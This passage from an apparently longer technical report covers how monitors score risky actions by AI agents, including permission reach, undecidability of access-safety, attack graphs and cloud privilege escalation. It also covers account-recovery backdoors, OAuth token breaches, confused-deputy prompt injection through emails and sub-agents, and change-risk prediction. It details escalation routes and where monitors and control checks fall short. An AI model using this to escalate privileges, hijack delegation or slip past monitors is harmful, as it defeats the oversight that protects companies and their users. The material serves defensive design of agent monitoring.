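| Operations the contractor can reach | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Reach gain | – | 2 | 23 |

A monitor that read only the administrator role's own list of permissions would have counted nine operations. It would have missed the contractor and also the backups, which the company would need if somebody deleted everything else.

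The counts are rough. A company that split "change" into five finer operations would get higher counts without being in more danger. If the company had 50 other ordinary accounts, the tool could assign roles to all of them, and the reach gain would be in the hundreds. So counts of 23 and 2 don't mean the administrator role is 11.5 times as dangerous.

The sets allow a firmer comparison because the administrator role's reach gain includes both items in the read-only role's. Someone with the larger set could do any harm possible with the smaller one, so the administrator grant is at least as dangerous. This holds however much the company cares about payroll compared with backups, so nobody has to choose weights. If the two grants are otherwise alike, the monitor should review the administrator grant first.

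Containment gives only a partial order, because many pairs of grants don't nest like this. If one role can read payroll and another can delete backups, neither reach gain contains the other, and a monitor needs some further judgement to rank them.

If the backup role needs a second person's approval, the tool cannot get it alone. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. A monitor could calculate reach twice, once stopping at every approval and once assuming that each approver says yes. The difference shows how much the company relies on its approvers. In this example it would be six of the 23 items, three for the tool and three for the contractor.

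### When no algorithm can give the answer

Real systems constantly create new accounts and files, and their rules for granting permissions can be elaborate. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a right can spread to someone who doesn't already have it.

The model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. If certain rights are in certain cells, a command can enter or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. A command "leaks" a right when it enters the right in a cell that didn't contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current table, could leak a given right.

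In small cases a person can answer this by inspection. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* describes a system with one user, alice, who owns a file that nobody can read. The only command that grants the right to read the file requires its owner to have that right already, so the right can never leak and the system is safe. Adding a command that lets owners give themselves the right to read makes the system unsafe, because alice can use it and then let anyone else read the file.

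The general proof uses a permission table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each square of the tape by a subject, and the symbol on that square by a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine reaches a new square. One particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore always tell whether a Turing machine will finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

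The proof concerns a single method for all systems, so it may still be possible to analyse a particular one. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one basic operation, although they thought such systems too simple to be realistic. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can always answer the question, but it may take impractically long.

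Tripunitara and Li later found errors in the 1976 paper. They corrected the proof about one-operation systems, and its conclusion still holds. They also showed that the general question remains undecidable under a more natural definition, in which a right counts as spreading only if it appears in a cell that lacked it at the start. That definition is closer to reach gain, because regaining a lost right adds nothing to what someone could originally do.

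If a monitor finds a route from the reporting tool to the payroll table, it can list the steps for anyone to check. Failing to find a route doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have stopped too early. A monitor that treats this result as "safe" will sometimes be wrong, so it should record how far it searched.

### A model with a fast answer

Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that the question becomes easy if the rules are few and fixed. Their take-grant model is a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special ones called take and grant. The computer scientist Matt Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules for transferring authority:

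- Take: a subject with the take right over something can copy any right which that thing has.
- Grant: a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right that the subject has.
- Create: a subject can make a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can delete its own rights over something.

Suppose the reporting tool has the take right over a deployment service, and the service can delete databases. The tool can simply take the right to delete them. But rights can also travel the other way. If the tool can read payroll data, the service can get that right too, even though it has no rights over the tool:

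1. The service creates an empty folder and gives itself the take and grant rights over it.
2. The tool uses its take right over the service to copy the grant right over the folder.
3. The tool grants the folder the right to read payroll data.
4. The service takes that right from the folder.

This needs both of them to cooperate, but an attacker who controls both can arrange that. The direction of a take or grant arrow between two active principals therefore doesn't matter. The test for whether a right can spread uses this fact to group connected active principals into "islands", whose members can all obtain one another's rights. It then looks for certain kinds of path between islands. The time it takes is proportional to the size of the graph, so twice as many accounts and connections take about twice as long to check.

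The model also distinguishes sharing from theft. A right can be shared if somebody could obtain it with everyone's help. It can be stolen if somebody could obtain it without any original holder granting it to anyone. Theft is more relevant to monitoring if the original holders are trusted staff.

This speed requires a less realistic model. Four fixed rules cannot represent a role that needs two approvers or works only from the office network. A monitor using a model this simple would report some routes that the real system blocks, and could miss others that depend on steps the model leaves out.

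### Attack graphs in companies

Security teams apply the same idea to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers on a company network. They map its accounts, groups, computers and permissions as a graph, which *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes as standard practice. The best-known tool, BloodHound, finds the path with the fewest steps from a given account to the domain administrator, the most powerful account on the network. Attackers also use BloodHound. Before it existed, they had to rely on experience and rules of thumb, according to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022).

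*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) measured how far such paths extended in one large organisation. In what the paper calls an identity snowball attack, an attacker takes over one computer, uses the accounts logged in there to take over other computers that those accounts administer, and repeats the process. The graph covered 197,631 computers, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, with about 4.5 million connections, over eight and a half days in March 2007. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen computers, an attacker could have taken over more than 1,000 others.

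Heat-ray, the researchers' system, looked for connections whose removal would cut this number most. A reviewer accepted or rejected each suggestion according to whether people seemed to need the access for their work, and Heat-ray learned from the answers. The first round cut the number of computers that could start an attack reaching more than 1,000 others to 453 of 1,000. The researchers attribute that drop to removing administrator rights from overly large groups, which took only nine approved changes. After ten rounds, the reviewer had accepted 1,745 of 9,000 suggestions in under three hours, and only 41 of the 1,000 computers could still start such an attack on the revised graph.

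They also tried simpler rules that considered each permission or account separately:

| Method | Computers, out of 1,000, from which an attacker could still take over more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Limit powerful accounts to logging in on one computer each | more than 770 |
| Remove administrator rights from the groups with the most members times machines | more than 500 |
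| Both rules together | more than 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

This is good evidence that the importance of a permission depends on where it sits in the graph. A monitor that scored grants by how many people are in a group, or how many machines it covers, would probably get many of them wrong. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers were choosing existing permissions to remove, while a monitor has to score new ones. They also studied only one organisation, almost 20 years ago, and they recalculated what attackers could reach but did not test whether real attacks became less common.

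In cloud accounts, the routes run through roles more than through logged-in users. Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed over 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a virtual machine whose role couldn't read the stored files but could take on a second role that could. A monitor that checked only the first role's own permissions would have found no access to customer data.

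Their system, TAC, uses the 219 templates to trace such routes. They tested it on 500 synthetic configurations, 31 public ones and two from real companies, and compared it with three existing tools. TAC found every escalation route that the other tools missed, including those in the two real configurations, where all three existing tools failed. Both real configurations had a route of five or more steps. Every test case contained at least one route, so the tests can show whether TAC misses routes but provide little evidence about false alarms. Hu and Khurshid argue that false alarms cannot occur because TAC reports a route only when it can list every step. That holds only as far as their templates match what Amazon's cloud allows.

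A monitor, particularly one run by an outside company, may not be able to see the whole permission table. A second version of TAC handles this by asking the customer one question at a time, such as whether a given role has a given permission. The customer can refuse to answer, and TAC relies only on confirmed answers. A monitor that worked this way for agents could prove that a grant opens a dangerous route, but could not conclude from unanswered questions that a grant is harmless.

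### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

Some permissions matter only in combination, so adding up a risk score for each one doesn't work. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives an example from Amazon's cloud, where the RunInstances permission lets a principal start virtual machines and PassRole lets it attach a role to a machine or service. If the reporting tool had only RunInstances, it could start a machine, but that machine would have no access to anything, and if it had only PassRole, it would have no machine to attach a role to. With both, it could start a machine with an administrator role and have it run any command.

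Suppose an agent gives the tool PassRole on Monday and RunInstances on Thursday. Monday's grant adds nothing to what anyone can do with the company's four data stores. Thursday's adds all 23 items from the earlier table. If the agent had made the grants in the opposite order, PassRole would have had the large reach gain and RunInstances none. Neither permission has a reach gain of its own that a designer could look up in a list. In general, as long as the available steps only add permissions,

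reach gain of two grants together ≥ reach gains of each grant alone, combined,

where "≥" means that the set on the left contains the set on the right and may contain more.

A monitor therefore has to recalculate from the current permission table each time and take other pending grants into account. If one agent requests PassRole and another requests RunInstances in the same minute, a monitor that checks each request against the old table will find both harmless and miss the access they give in combination. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined access among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

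Auditors handle dangerous combinations of permissions with separation-of-duties rules, which stop one person from holding two powers that should check each other. For example, the person who adds suppliers to an accounting system should not also approve payments, because they could invent a supplier and pay it. Some companies forbid anyone to hold both permissions. Others let a manager hold both but not use them on the same transaction, which suits small teams where people have to cover for each other.

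Reach calculations don't replace these rules. PassRole and RunInstances together produce new permissions, which show up in the graph. Inventing a supplier and paying it produces none, since the person was already allowed to do both. The harm comes from what the two steps achieve in the business, so someone who understands the business has to write the rule. The rule also has to treat an agent and its sub-agents as one person, or the agent could divide the two duties between them.

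### Temporary access

Old permissions tend to accumulate. Dunagan and colleagues describe administrators who moved to a new set of servers and kept their rights over the old ones. In another example, somebody gives a large group access to a computer for a presentation because nobody has chosen the speaker yet, and then forgets to revoke the access.

Privileged access management is the practice of handing out powerful permissions only when someone needs them, and keeping track of their use. In the billing example, it might work like this:

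1. The agent requests a named role for the reporting tool, with a reason and a length of time.
2. A written rule or a person other than the requester approves or refuses.
3. The system adds the role, or gives the tool a credential that works only for the approved period.
4. While the tool has the role, the system records what it does.
5. When the time runs out, the system removes the role and closes any open sessions.
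6. Every few months, a reviewer looks for permanent permissions that nobody has used and removes them.

Reach gain is most useful at the approval step. A rule could approve the read-only role automatically, since it adds two items, and send the administrator role to a person with a list of what it would newly allow. An approver learns much more from a list such as "can delete payroll, can delete backups" than from the role's name.

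OpenAI similarly advises companies to avoid giving agents long-lived or shared passwords and keys. Instead, each task should get its own token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action. Before taking a sensitive action, the agent needs a new grant or a stronger approval.

If the tool needs billing data for one hour a month, a permanent role is available for about 730 hours a month and a temporary one for a single hour. An attacker who breaks into the tool at a random moment and acts at once has about a 0.14% chance of finding the temporary role active, compared with 100% for the permanent one. But an attacker who can wait inside the tool until the next monthly report can still use the role. Expiry therefore helps most when attackers are in a hurry or the company is likely to notice them before the next grant. We can't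 tell from this arithmetic how often either is true.

Shortening the life of a credential does not help much if the permissions behind it never expire. When someone logs in to a computer, it stores a credential that an attacker can steal. Dunagan and colleagues ran a simulation in which every computer destroyed this credential immediately after the login, and started attacks from 100 random computers. In the median case, the attacker still took over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days, because people kept logging in and each login exposed a fresh credential for an account with permanent administrator rights.

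A temporary role can also leave permanent access behind, because the keys and roles that the tool creates or hands out can outlast an expiry just as they can a revocation. A monitor can account for this by adding a time period to each item in the reach gain, for example "the tool can read billing data until 31 December". If the tool could use an hour-long administrator role to give itself lasting access, that role's reach gain contains the reach gain of a year-long read-only role, and the monitor should again put the administrator role first. If the system prevents roles from creating anything that outlives them, the administrator role's reach gain ends after an hour. Neither reach gain then contains the other, so containment doesn't determine which role to put first.

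### Unused permissions

The Heat-ray data allow a rough estimate of how many permissions go unused. The organisation had given individual accounts administrator rights over particular computers in 309,182 cases. In eight and a half days, the researchers recorded logins for only 130,796 distinct pairs of account and computer. Even if every one of those logins had used such a right, 58% of the rights would have had no matching login during the study.

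That figure probably overstates the waste. Administrators can use some rights remotely without logging in, and a little over a week is too short to catch a quarterly update or an emergency repair. Dunagan and colleagues' rule for overly large groups was to remove the group's rights and restore them only for the accounts that had logged in. A company that did this automatically would sooner or later lock out someone handling a crisis. It could reduce that risk by checking a longer period and letting people who lose a permission request temporary access and get it quickly.

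Unused permissions also differ in how much they matter. An old right to read a test database may add nothing to anyone's reach, while a forgotten role can connect two parts of a network. A reviewer with limited time would do better to calculate how much reach would shrink without each unused permission, and start with the permissions that would reduce it most.

Systems for managing privileged access usually focus on permissions that administrators have listed as powerful, but the dangerous routes may lie elsewhere. SpecterOps (2025), the company behind BloodHound, argues this using an attack by the group Storm-0501, which repeatedly stole credentials, gained domain administrator rights and then moved into the victim's cloud accounts. SpecterOps says privileged access management could not have prevented the attack, because these systems control explicit permissions and first logins but not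 the chains of relationships that the attackers followed. The company sells a tool for finding those chains, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Heat-ray results support the narrower claim that rules about individual accounts leave many routes open.

### Permissions that change with an agent's risk

Temporary access normally ends at a set time, but Microsoft wants to adjust it while an agent is working. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced new features for this on 19 October 2026. They are part of Microsoft 365 E7, a business software package, and Project Perception, a security system Microsoft introduced in July. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, reports that the controls grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk rises.

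*Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that finds the agents running in a company by combining data on identities, files, cloud services, devices and network traffic. The company can then assign each agent an identity, permissions and policies. When an agent tries to do something, the system calculates the risk of that action at that moment. Other AI agents, which Microsoft calls Guardian Agents, supervise the agent and intervene as the risk goes up. According to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026), the system can block an agent from making changes, require a human to step in or shut the agent down.

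This could catch an agent that starts a task harmlessly and then begins to behave strangely, which a single check at the start would miss. But Lagonsin reports no false positive or miss rates, and doesn't explain how the signals turn into a score. A score for the agent's current behaviour also doesn't measure the reach gain of a grant. An agent that has been behaving normally can still grant an administrator role by mistake, and its good behaviour doesn't make the role less powerful.

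If the agent gives the reporting tool an administrator role at nine o'clock and the agent's risk score rises at ten, taking away the agent's own permissions does not remove the tool's role. OpenAI's guide advises companies that suspend an agent to end the affected sessions and check that they have contained any access the agent has already passed on. If the agent was meant to remove the tool's role once the report was finished, it may no longer have the permissions to do so. The system therefore has to track which grants the agent made and either revoke them or pass the job to someone who can.

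## Account links and delegations: authority passed along a chain

A permission grant has a named holder, so a monitor can list what that holder gains, but an account link gives access to whoever controls the other account, now or later. If the agent links the reporting tool's vendor account to the company's account, it gives access to the tool, any vendor employee who can use that account, and anyone who steals its login. Delegation causes a similar problem because a sub-agent that receives authority may pass it on again.

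### Ways to link accounts

One account can depend on another through sign-in, recovery or app consent:

- With single sign-on, a person uses one account, such as a Google account, to sign in to other services. Anyone who gets into the Google account can open those services too.
- For recovery, a service sends a reset link or code to an email address or phone number. Anyone who can read the message can take over the account.
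- With app consent, a user lets an outside program act on an account. The user clicks "Allow", and the service gives the program an access token, usually through a standard called OAuth. Many programs also get a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who has these tokens often needs neither the password nor the second proof of identity.

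*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) maps such dependencies with account access graphs, a model from 2019. The nodes are accounts, devices and credentials such as passwords and fingerprints. An arrow from one node to another means the first helps to open the second. Arrows of the same colour leading to a node are needed together, and each colour is a separate way to open it.

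In one of their examples, the owner of an email account normally signs in with a password but can also recover the account with a text message. The owner's phone needs a fingerprint or PIN to unlock, but its lock screen shows incoming messages in full. A thief with the locked phone can request a recovery code, read it on the screen and take over the email account.

Hammann and colleagues call this a backdoor, meaning a recovery route that works for an attacker who could not use the normal login. Whether a route is a backdoor depends on the attacker. Somebody who persuades the phone company to move the owner's number to a new SIM card can also use this one, but somebody who has only stolen passwords cannot. A backdoor into a single sign-on account also gives the attacker access to every service that the account opens.

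The researchers drew a graph for each of 20 people, and each graph had between 30 and 59 nodes. Seven people had at least one loop of accounts or devices that led back to each other. In three of the loops, two email accounts were recovery addresses for each other, so an attacker who took either one could get both. The participants were mostly young adults describing their own accounts, and the study did not measure how often attackers use such links.

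### Scoring an account by its weakest route

Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, use these graphs to score accounts as low, medium or high. A password or PIN scores low, a code from a text message or an app scores medium, and a physical security key or smart card scores high. Two rules combine the scores:

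score of (A and B) = the higher of the two scores

score of (A or B) = the lower of the two scores

An attacker needs only the easier of A and B if either is enough to log in, but must also get hold of the harder one if the login requires both.

Suppose the company's billing administrator signs in to a work account with a password and a security key, so the account scores high. The work account is the only way into the cloud console, the payroll system and the file store. The customer database requires both the work account and a second security key. While connecting the reporting tool, the agent adds the outside contractor's email address as a recovery address for the work account, so that the contractor can restore the connection if it fails at night. The contractor's email account is protected only by a password.

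| Account | What opens it | Before the link | After the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work account | Password and security key, or (after the link) the contractor's email | High | Low |
| Cloud console | Work account | High | Low |
| Payroll system | Work account | High | Low |
| File store | Work account | High | Low |
| Customer database | Work account and a second security key | High | High |

The agent removed the protection from four accounts by changing one setting on one account. If the contractor's email also required a code from an app, all four would fall to medium.

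When a link is added, a monitor can check whether it is an alternative route (an "or"), which can never raise an account's score, or an extra required step (an "and"), which can never lower it. The monitor can then recalculate the score of every account that depends on the changed one. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* extends the model to cover such changes, including users or attackers adding and removing credentials. The score complements reach gain, which would list what the contractor can now access but not how easily somebody could pose as the contractor.

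The scoring is crude because two medium steps together score no higher than a single medium step. The graphs also leave out checks that vary from login to login. Google, for example, asks for different proof depending on the user's device or browser.

In practice, a monitor often cannot detect how well the owner of an outside account protects it. Büttner and Gruschka had this problem when they surveyed 185 people about their Google and Apple accounts, so they scored the security of every recovery email as low as a precaution. A monitor that did the same would give the same warning for a well-protected outside account as for a carelessly protected one.

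Recovery links also help people who lose their phones or forget their passwords. Büttner and Gruschka calculate a separate score for lockout risk. An owner who can get in with a remembered password plus a tablet, or with a phone alone, scores 2, because losing any one of these is harmless but losing both the phone and the tablet could lock the owner out. Without the phone route, the score falls to 1. They found that many users would lose access after losing a single device. So when a monitor blocks the contractor's address, it would help to suggest a safer backup, such as a spare security key.

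### A breach that began with "Allow All"

Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites, disclosed in April 2026 that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that one of its employees used. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) gives the toolmaker's account. In June 2025, Context AI released an office suite whose AI agents helped build presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could act in users' other applications. At least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, but Vercel's settings apparently allowed an employee to approve this much access to its Google Workspace, Google's package of email and documents for companies.

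The two companies' statements together give this sequence:

1. By March 2026, an attacker had broken into Context AI's cloud environment and had probably stolen users' OAuth tokens.
2. The attacker apparently used one of the tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
3. That account gave the attacker access to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
4. From there, the attacker got into a Vercel environment and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and access keys.

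The attacker got only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". But Vercel warned that these could include working keys, and that deleting their projects would not be enough to protect customers, because the stolen keys might still give access to their other systems.

When the employee made the link, a monitor would have shown that an outside app for helping with documents was requesting every permission. It could not have shown the attack, which came up to nine months later. Context AI stopped the intrusion in March but learned only in April that the attacker had probably also taken tokens, which shutting down the product could not recover.

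Context AI points to Vercel's permission settings, and Vercel points to the compromise of Context AI. Each company has a reason to stress the other's part in the breach, but their accounts of the attack route are consistent.

A vendor that holds tokens for many companies can expose all of those companies at once. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2025 attack that used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

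Some companies had also connected Drift to their email. The attacker could read only the email accounts that somebody had specifically linked. This narrower link limited the damage, even though the vendor had lost the tokens. Neither breach helps estimate a base rate, which would require counting similar links that never led to harm.

### The confused deputy

An attacker doesn't always need to steal a token, because a program can be tricked into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which turns source code into software that a computer can run. Lecture slides with the same title, *The Confused Deputy*, set out the steps:

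1. The compiler has permission to write to a billing file, where it records how much computer time people use. Ordinary users cannot write to this file.
2. The compiler also lets users choose a file for its debugging output.
3. A user gives the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to the billing file. It may, so the debugging output overwrites the bills.

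The operating system checked the compiler's permission when it should have checked the user's. The compiler had authority from two sources, and a file name does not show which one applies.

One solution is for the user to give a reference that carries permission to write to the file, instead of only the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no such reference to give. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach all the way from the user to the tool.

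They describe how an agent can make the compiler's mistake. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. An attacker can put the request in any text the agent reads, whereas the compiler's attacker had to fill in a particular field.

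### Authority may only narrow

The standard rule for delegation is that each step may narrow authority but never widen it. If *A*₀ is what the user authorised, *A*₁ what the agent receives and *A*₂ what the sub-agent receives, then

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂,

where "⊇" means that the set on the left contains the set on the right. Each item in a set is an operation on a resource until a certain time. If the user allows the agent to read billing data until 31 December, the agent may let a sub-agent read it until five o'clock today. It may not let the sub-agent change the data or read it in January.

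A monitor has to start this comparison from the user's request. Suppose the user asked for nothing involving payroll, but the agent, which has an administrator role for other work, gives the sub-agent a token that can read billing and payroll data. A monitor that compared the token only with the agent's role would approve it, because the token is narrower than the role.

Some tokens enforce the rule by design. A macaroon is a token that carries its own restrictions. Its holder can add more, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient, but cannot remove any, so an agent can make a weaker token for a sub-agent. However, the service that receives the token must be able to check the restrictions. A service that only recognises "read files" cannot enforce "read only the files needed for this report".

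Narrowing also helps little if the first grant is far too broad. After the Vercel employee clicked "Allow All", almost anything the office suite's agents did would have been within their authority.

### What a monitor can read from a chain

Several features of a delegation are visible before anyone uses it:

| Feature | What the monitor checks | Warning sign in the billing example |
|---|---|---|
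| Length | How many times the authority has changed hands | The sub-agent has started another sub-agent, and the user's limits are missing from its instructions. |
| Origin | Which person started the task | The token identifies the agent's software but no person. |
| Scope | Whether each step stays within the one before it and within the request | "Read billing" has become "manage billing". |
| Expiry | Whether the authority ends when the task does | The report is finished, but the token works until Friday. |
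| Organisations | Whether the chain leaves the company | The vendor's own agent has received the token. |

Surapani and colleagues propose a similar list for scoring the risk of a tool call: whether the chain is complete, whether authority narrowed, when it expires and whether it crosses organisations. They treat how to calibrate such scores as an open question, so a designer would have to guess how to weight each feature. Chain length is probably the weakest sign of risk on its own, since four steps that each narrow the authority may be safer than one that passes on an administrator's token.

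Organisations often cannot trace a chain of delegation back to its origin. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They caution that such surveys may reflect commercial interests.

Agents can show where their authority came from by signing a record of each delegation, starting with the person's original authorisation. A monitor can then check the whole chain. But a signature only proves that the holder of a key passed on some authority, not that the person who asked for a billing report wanted the reporting tool to have an administrator role.

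Expiry dates can also mislead, because a token expires at a set time regardless of the task's status. It may stay valid after the task is cancelled, or expire in the middle of a long one. Cancelling a task also requires stopping its sub-agents and any calls already under way, which Surapani and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### Why a sub-agent's task looks authorised

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task among sub-agents. It writes each sub-agent's instructions, which take the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's conversation. Suppose the user asked for a reporting tool to have read-only access, but the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to give it an administrator role. To a monitor that sees only the sub-agent's conversation, granting that role will appear authorized because it matches the instructions.

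Anthropic addresses this in Claude Code's auto mode by checking the hand-off at both ends. Before the sub-agent starts, the monitor compares its task with what the user wrote and can block the delegation. At this stage, the comparison can still show that the administrator role came from the orchestrator rather than the user. The same monitor then checks the sub-agent's actions, as it does the orchestrator's.

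When the sub-agent finishes, the monitor reviews everything the sub-agent did. Even if the task was harmless at the start, a file or web page could have hijacked the sub-agent along the way. If the monitor finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results before the orchestrator reads them.

The check on return comes too late to prevent a grant, and a warning does not revoke a role. The check may still keep the orchestrator from following instructions that an attacker planted in the results. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent like a computer worm.

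Anthropic reports error rates for the monitor as a whole but not for the hand-off checks. A vague delegation would probably be the hardest case to catch. If the orchestrator only writes "connect the reporting tool", the task looks fine at the hand-off, and the sub-agent may then choose the administrator role on its own. To detect this, the monitor would need access to the user's original request while the sub-agent works.

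### What existing systems cover

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how systems authorise agents' actions. They divide the principals in a chain into five layers:

- the human user
- the organisation that runs the agent
- the orchestrator
- the sub-agents
- the tools and services that carry out the actions

Authority should decrease at each step from the user down to the tools. Tools pass text back up the same chain, so an email in an inbox can end up influencing the orchestrator.

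The review sets seven requirements and rates how well ten types of mechanism meet them. It also rates particular setups, including a tool server that uses MCP with OAuth, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents:

| Requirement | Best rating for any type of mechanism | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action traces back through a verified chain of principals. | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |
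| Each delegation states what it allows. | Substantial | Substantial | Partial |
| Authority only narrows. | Complete | None | None |
| The task limits what an agent may learn by combining tools. | Partial | None | None |
| Authority ends with the task, and someone can revoke it. | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
| An independent control checks each call before it runs. | Complete | Substantial | Substantial |
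| Tamper-resistant records lead back to a person. | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |

"Complete" means a mechanism does everything within its own scope, which may be small. A sandbox can control every file an agent touches on one computer, but it cannot determine whether an email was part of the task. The reviewers based the ratings on published documents and did not test the systems. A rating of "none" means only that they found no mechanism of that type in their sources.

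The gap between what is possible and what these setups do is widest for narrowing, which means passing on only part of the delegated authority. Some tokens guarantee narrowing, but neither setup has it. In Bedrock, an agent calls another agent using permissions attached to its role, rather than passing on a smaller share of what the user delegated. The reviewers also rated a hypothetical setup in which agents from two organisations work together without a shared login system or shared records, and it met none of the seven requirements.

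Limits on combined information are the only requirement for which no type of mechanism rates above partial. An assistant allowed to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Each read is permitted, so a monitor that checks one call at a time finds nothing wrong.

A reach calculation would also miss the problem, because combining facts, unlike combining PassRole and RunInstances, creates no new permissions. Some systems can track which sources went into an agent's output, but Surapani and colleagues found none that compares the accumulated information with what the task needs.

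## Configuration changes: outages and weakened safeguards

If the agent in the billing example switches off the audit alert, nobody gains a permission, so the change has a reach gain of zero, but it can still do harm. A configuration change may break a service or remove a protection, so that later harm becomes easier or goes unnoticed.

*Rex* (Mehta, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from Microsoft. When a data centre gets a new type of machine, operators have to update one file that lists machine types and another that records which machines sit in which rack. In one case they missed the second file, which could have disrupted the service. In the other, an engineer renamed a small service but left the old name in the file of firewall rules. The service would probably have kept working, but its firewall rules would no longer have applied.

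The same setting can cause an outage or weaken a safeguard, depending on how an agent changes it. If the agent closes a network port that customers use, they complain within minutes. Opening a port to the whole internet prompts no complaints, so an attacker may be the first to notice.

### Predicting which changes cause incidents

Companies that run large online services record every software change and investigate serious outages, so researchers can check which changes led to harm. Few other kinds of action without a monetary amount have such records.

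Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe how Meta scores the risk of each code change before it goes live. The company's standard model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its features include:

- the size of the change relative to the files it alters
- the number of files, and how many people have worked on them
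- whether the same file or folder was involved in an earlier incident
- whether the code belongs to a critical service
- the complexity of the files and their programming language
- the author's experience

The outcome label is whether the change caused a serious incident, which can be an outage or a major problem with privacy, security or billing. Experts at Meta review every such incident and identify the cause. Just-in-time defect prediction estimates, when a programmer submits a code change, whether it will introduce a bug. Most research on it has much noisier labels, because researchers usually guess which change introduced a bug by looking at the later change that fixed it.

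Abreu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to predict incidents from a change's title, test plan and code. They tested both models on about 181,000 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused an incident:

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by holding changes at random | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
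| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Both models are far better than chance, but most of the changes they hold back are harmless. At the 10% level, the language model would hold about 18,000 changes to catch 129 harmful ones, or about one in 140. This was still an improvement for Meta, which used the scores during periods such as Black Friday, when it would otherwise have frozen nearly all changes. But people would soon ignore a monitor that sent them all 18,000 changes to review.

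Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, studied 175,000 changes at the Dutch bank ING, about 2.4% of which staff had linked to a high-priority incident. The bank's existing rules scored each change from 0 to 100. For a randomly chosen pair of one harmful and one harmless change, the rules scored the harmful one higher about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The best machine-learning model did so 71% of the time. But at most 5% of the changes that any model flagged had caused an incident. The study also reports a "weighted recall" of up to 93%, but this isn't the share of incidents caught, since a model that never flagged anything would score about 98% by the same formula.

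At the Royal Bank of Canada, people who want to make a change fill in a questionnaire about its risk. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible replacement that ignores these answers and uses records of the application's importance, how many other applications depend on it and its past incidents. The system also finds the 100 most similar past changes and adds up the severity of the incidents they caused. In a test, it caught 22 of 35 harmful changes (63%), compared with about 20% for the questionnaire. This is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own description of its action's risk.

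About 55% of the system's alarms were correct, but 35 of the 203 changes in the test set were harmful, a much higher share than ING's base rate. At ING's base rate, with the same error rates, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

### Scoring changes written by AI

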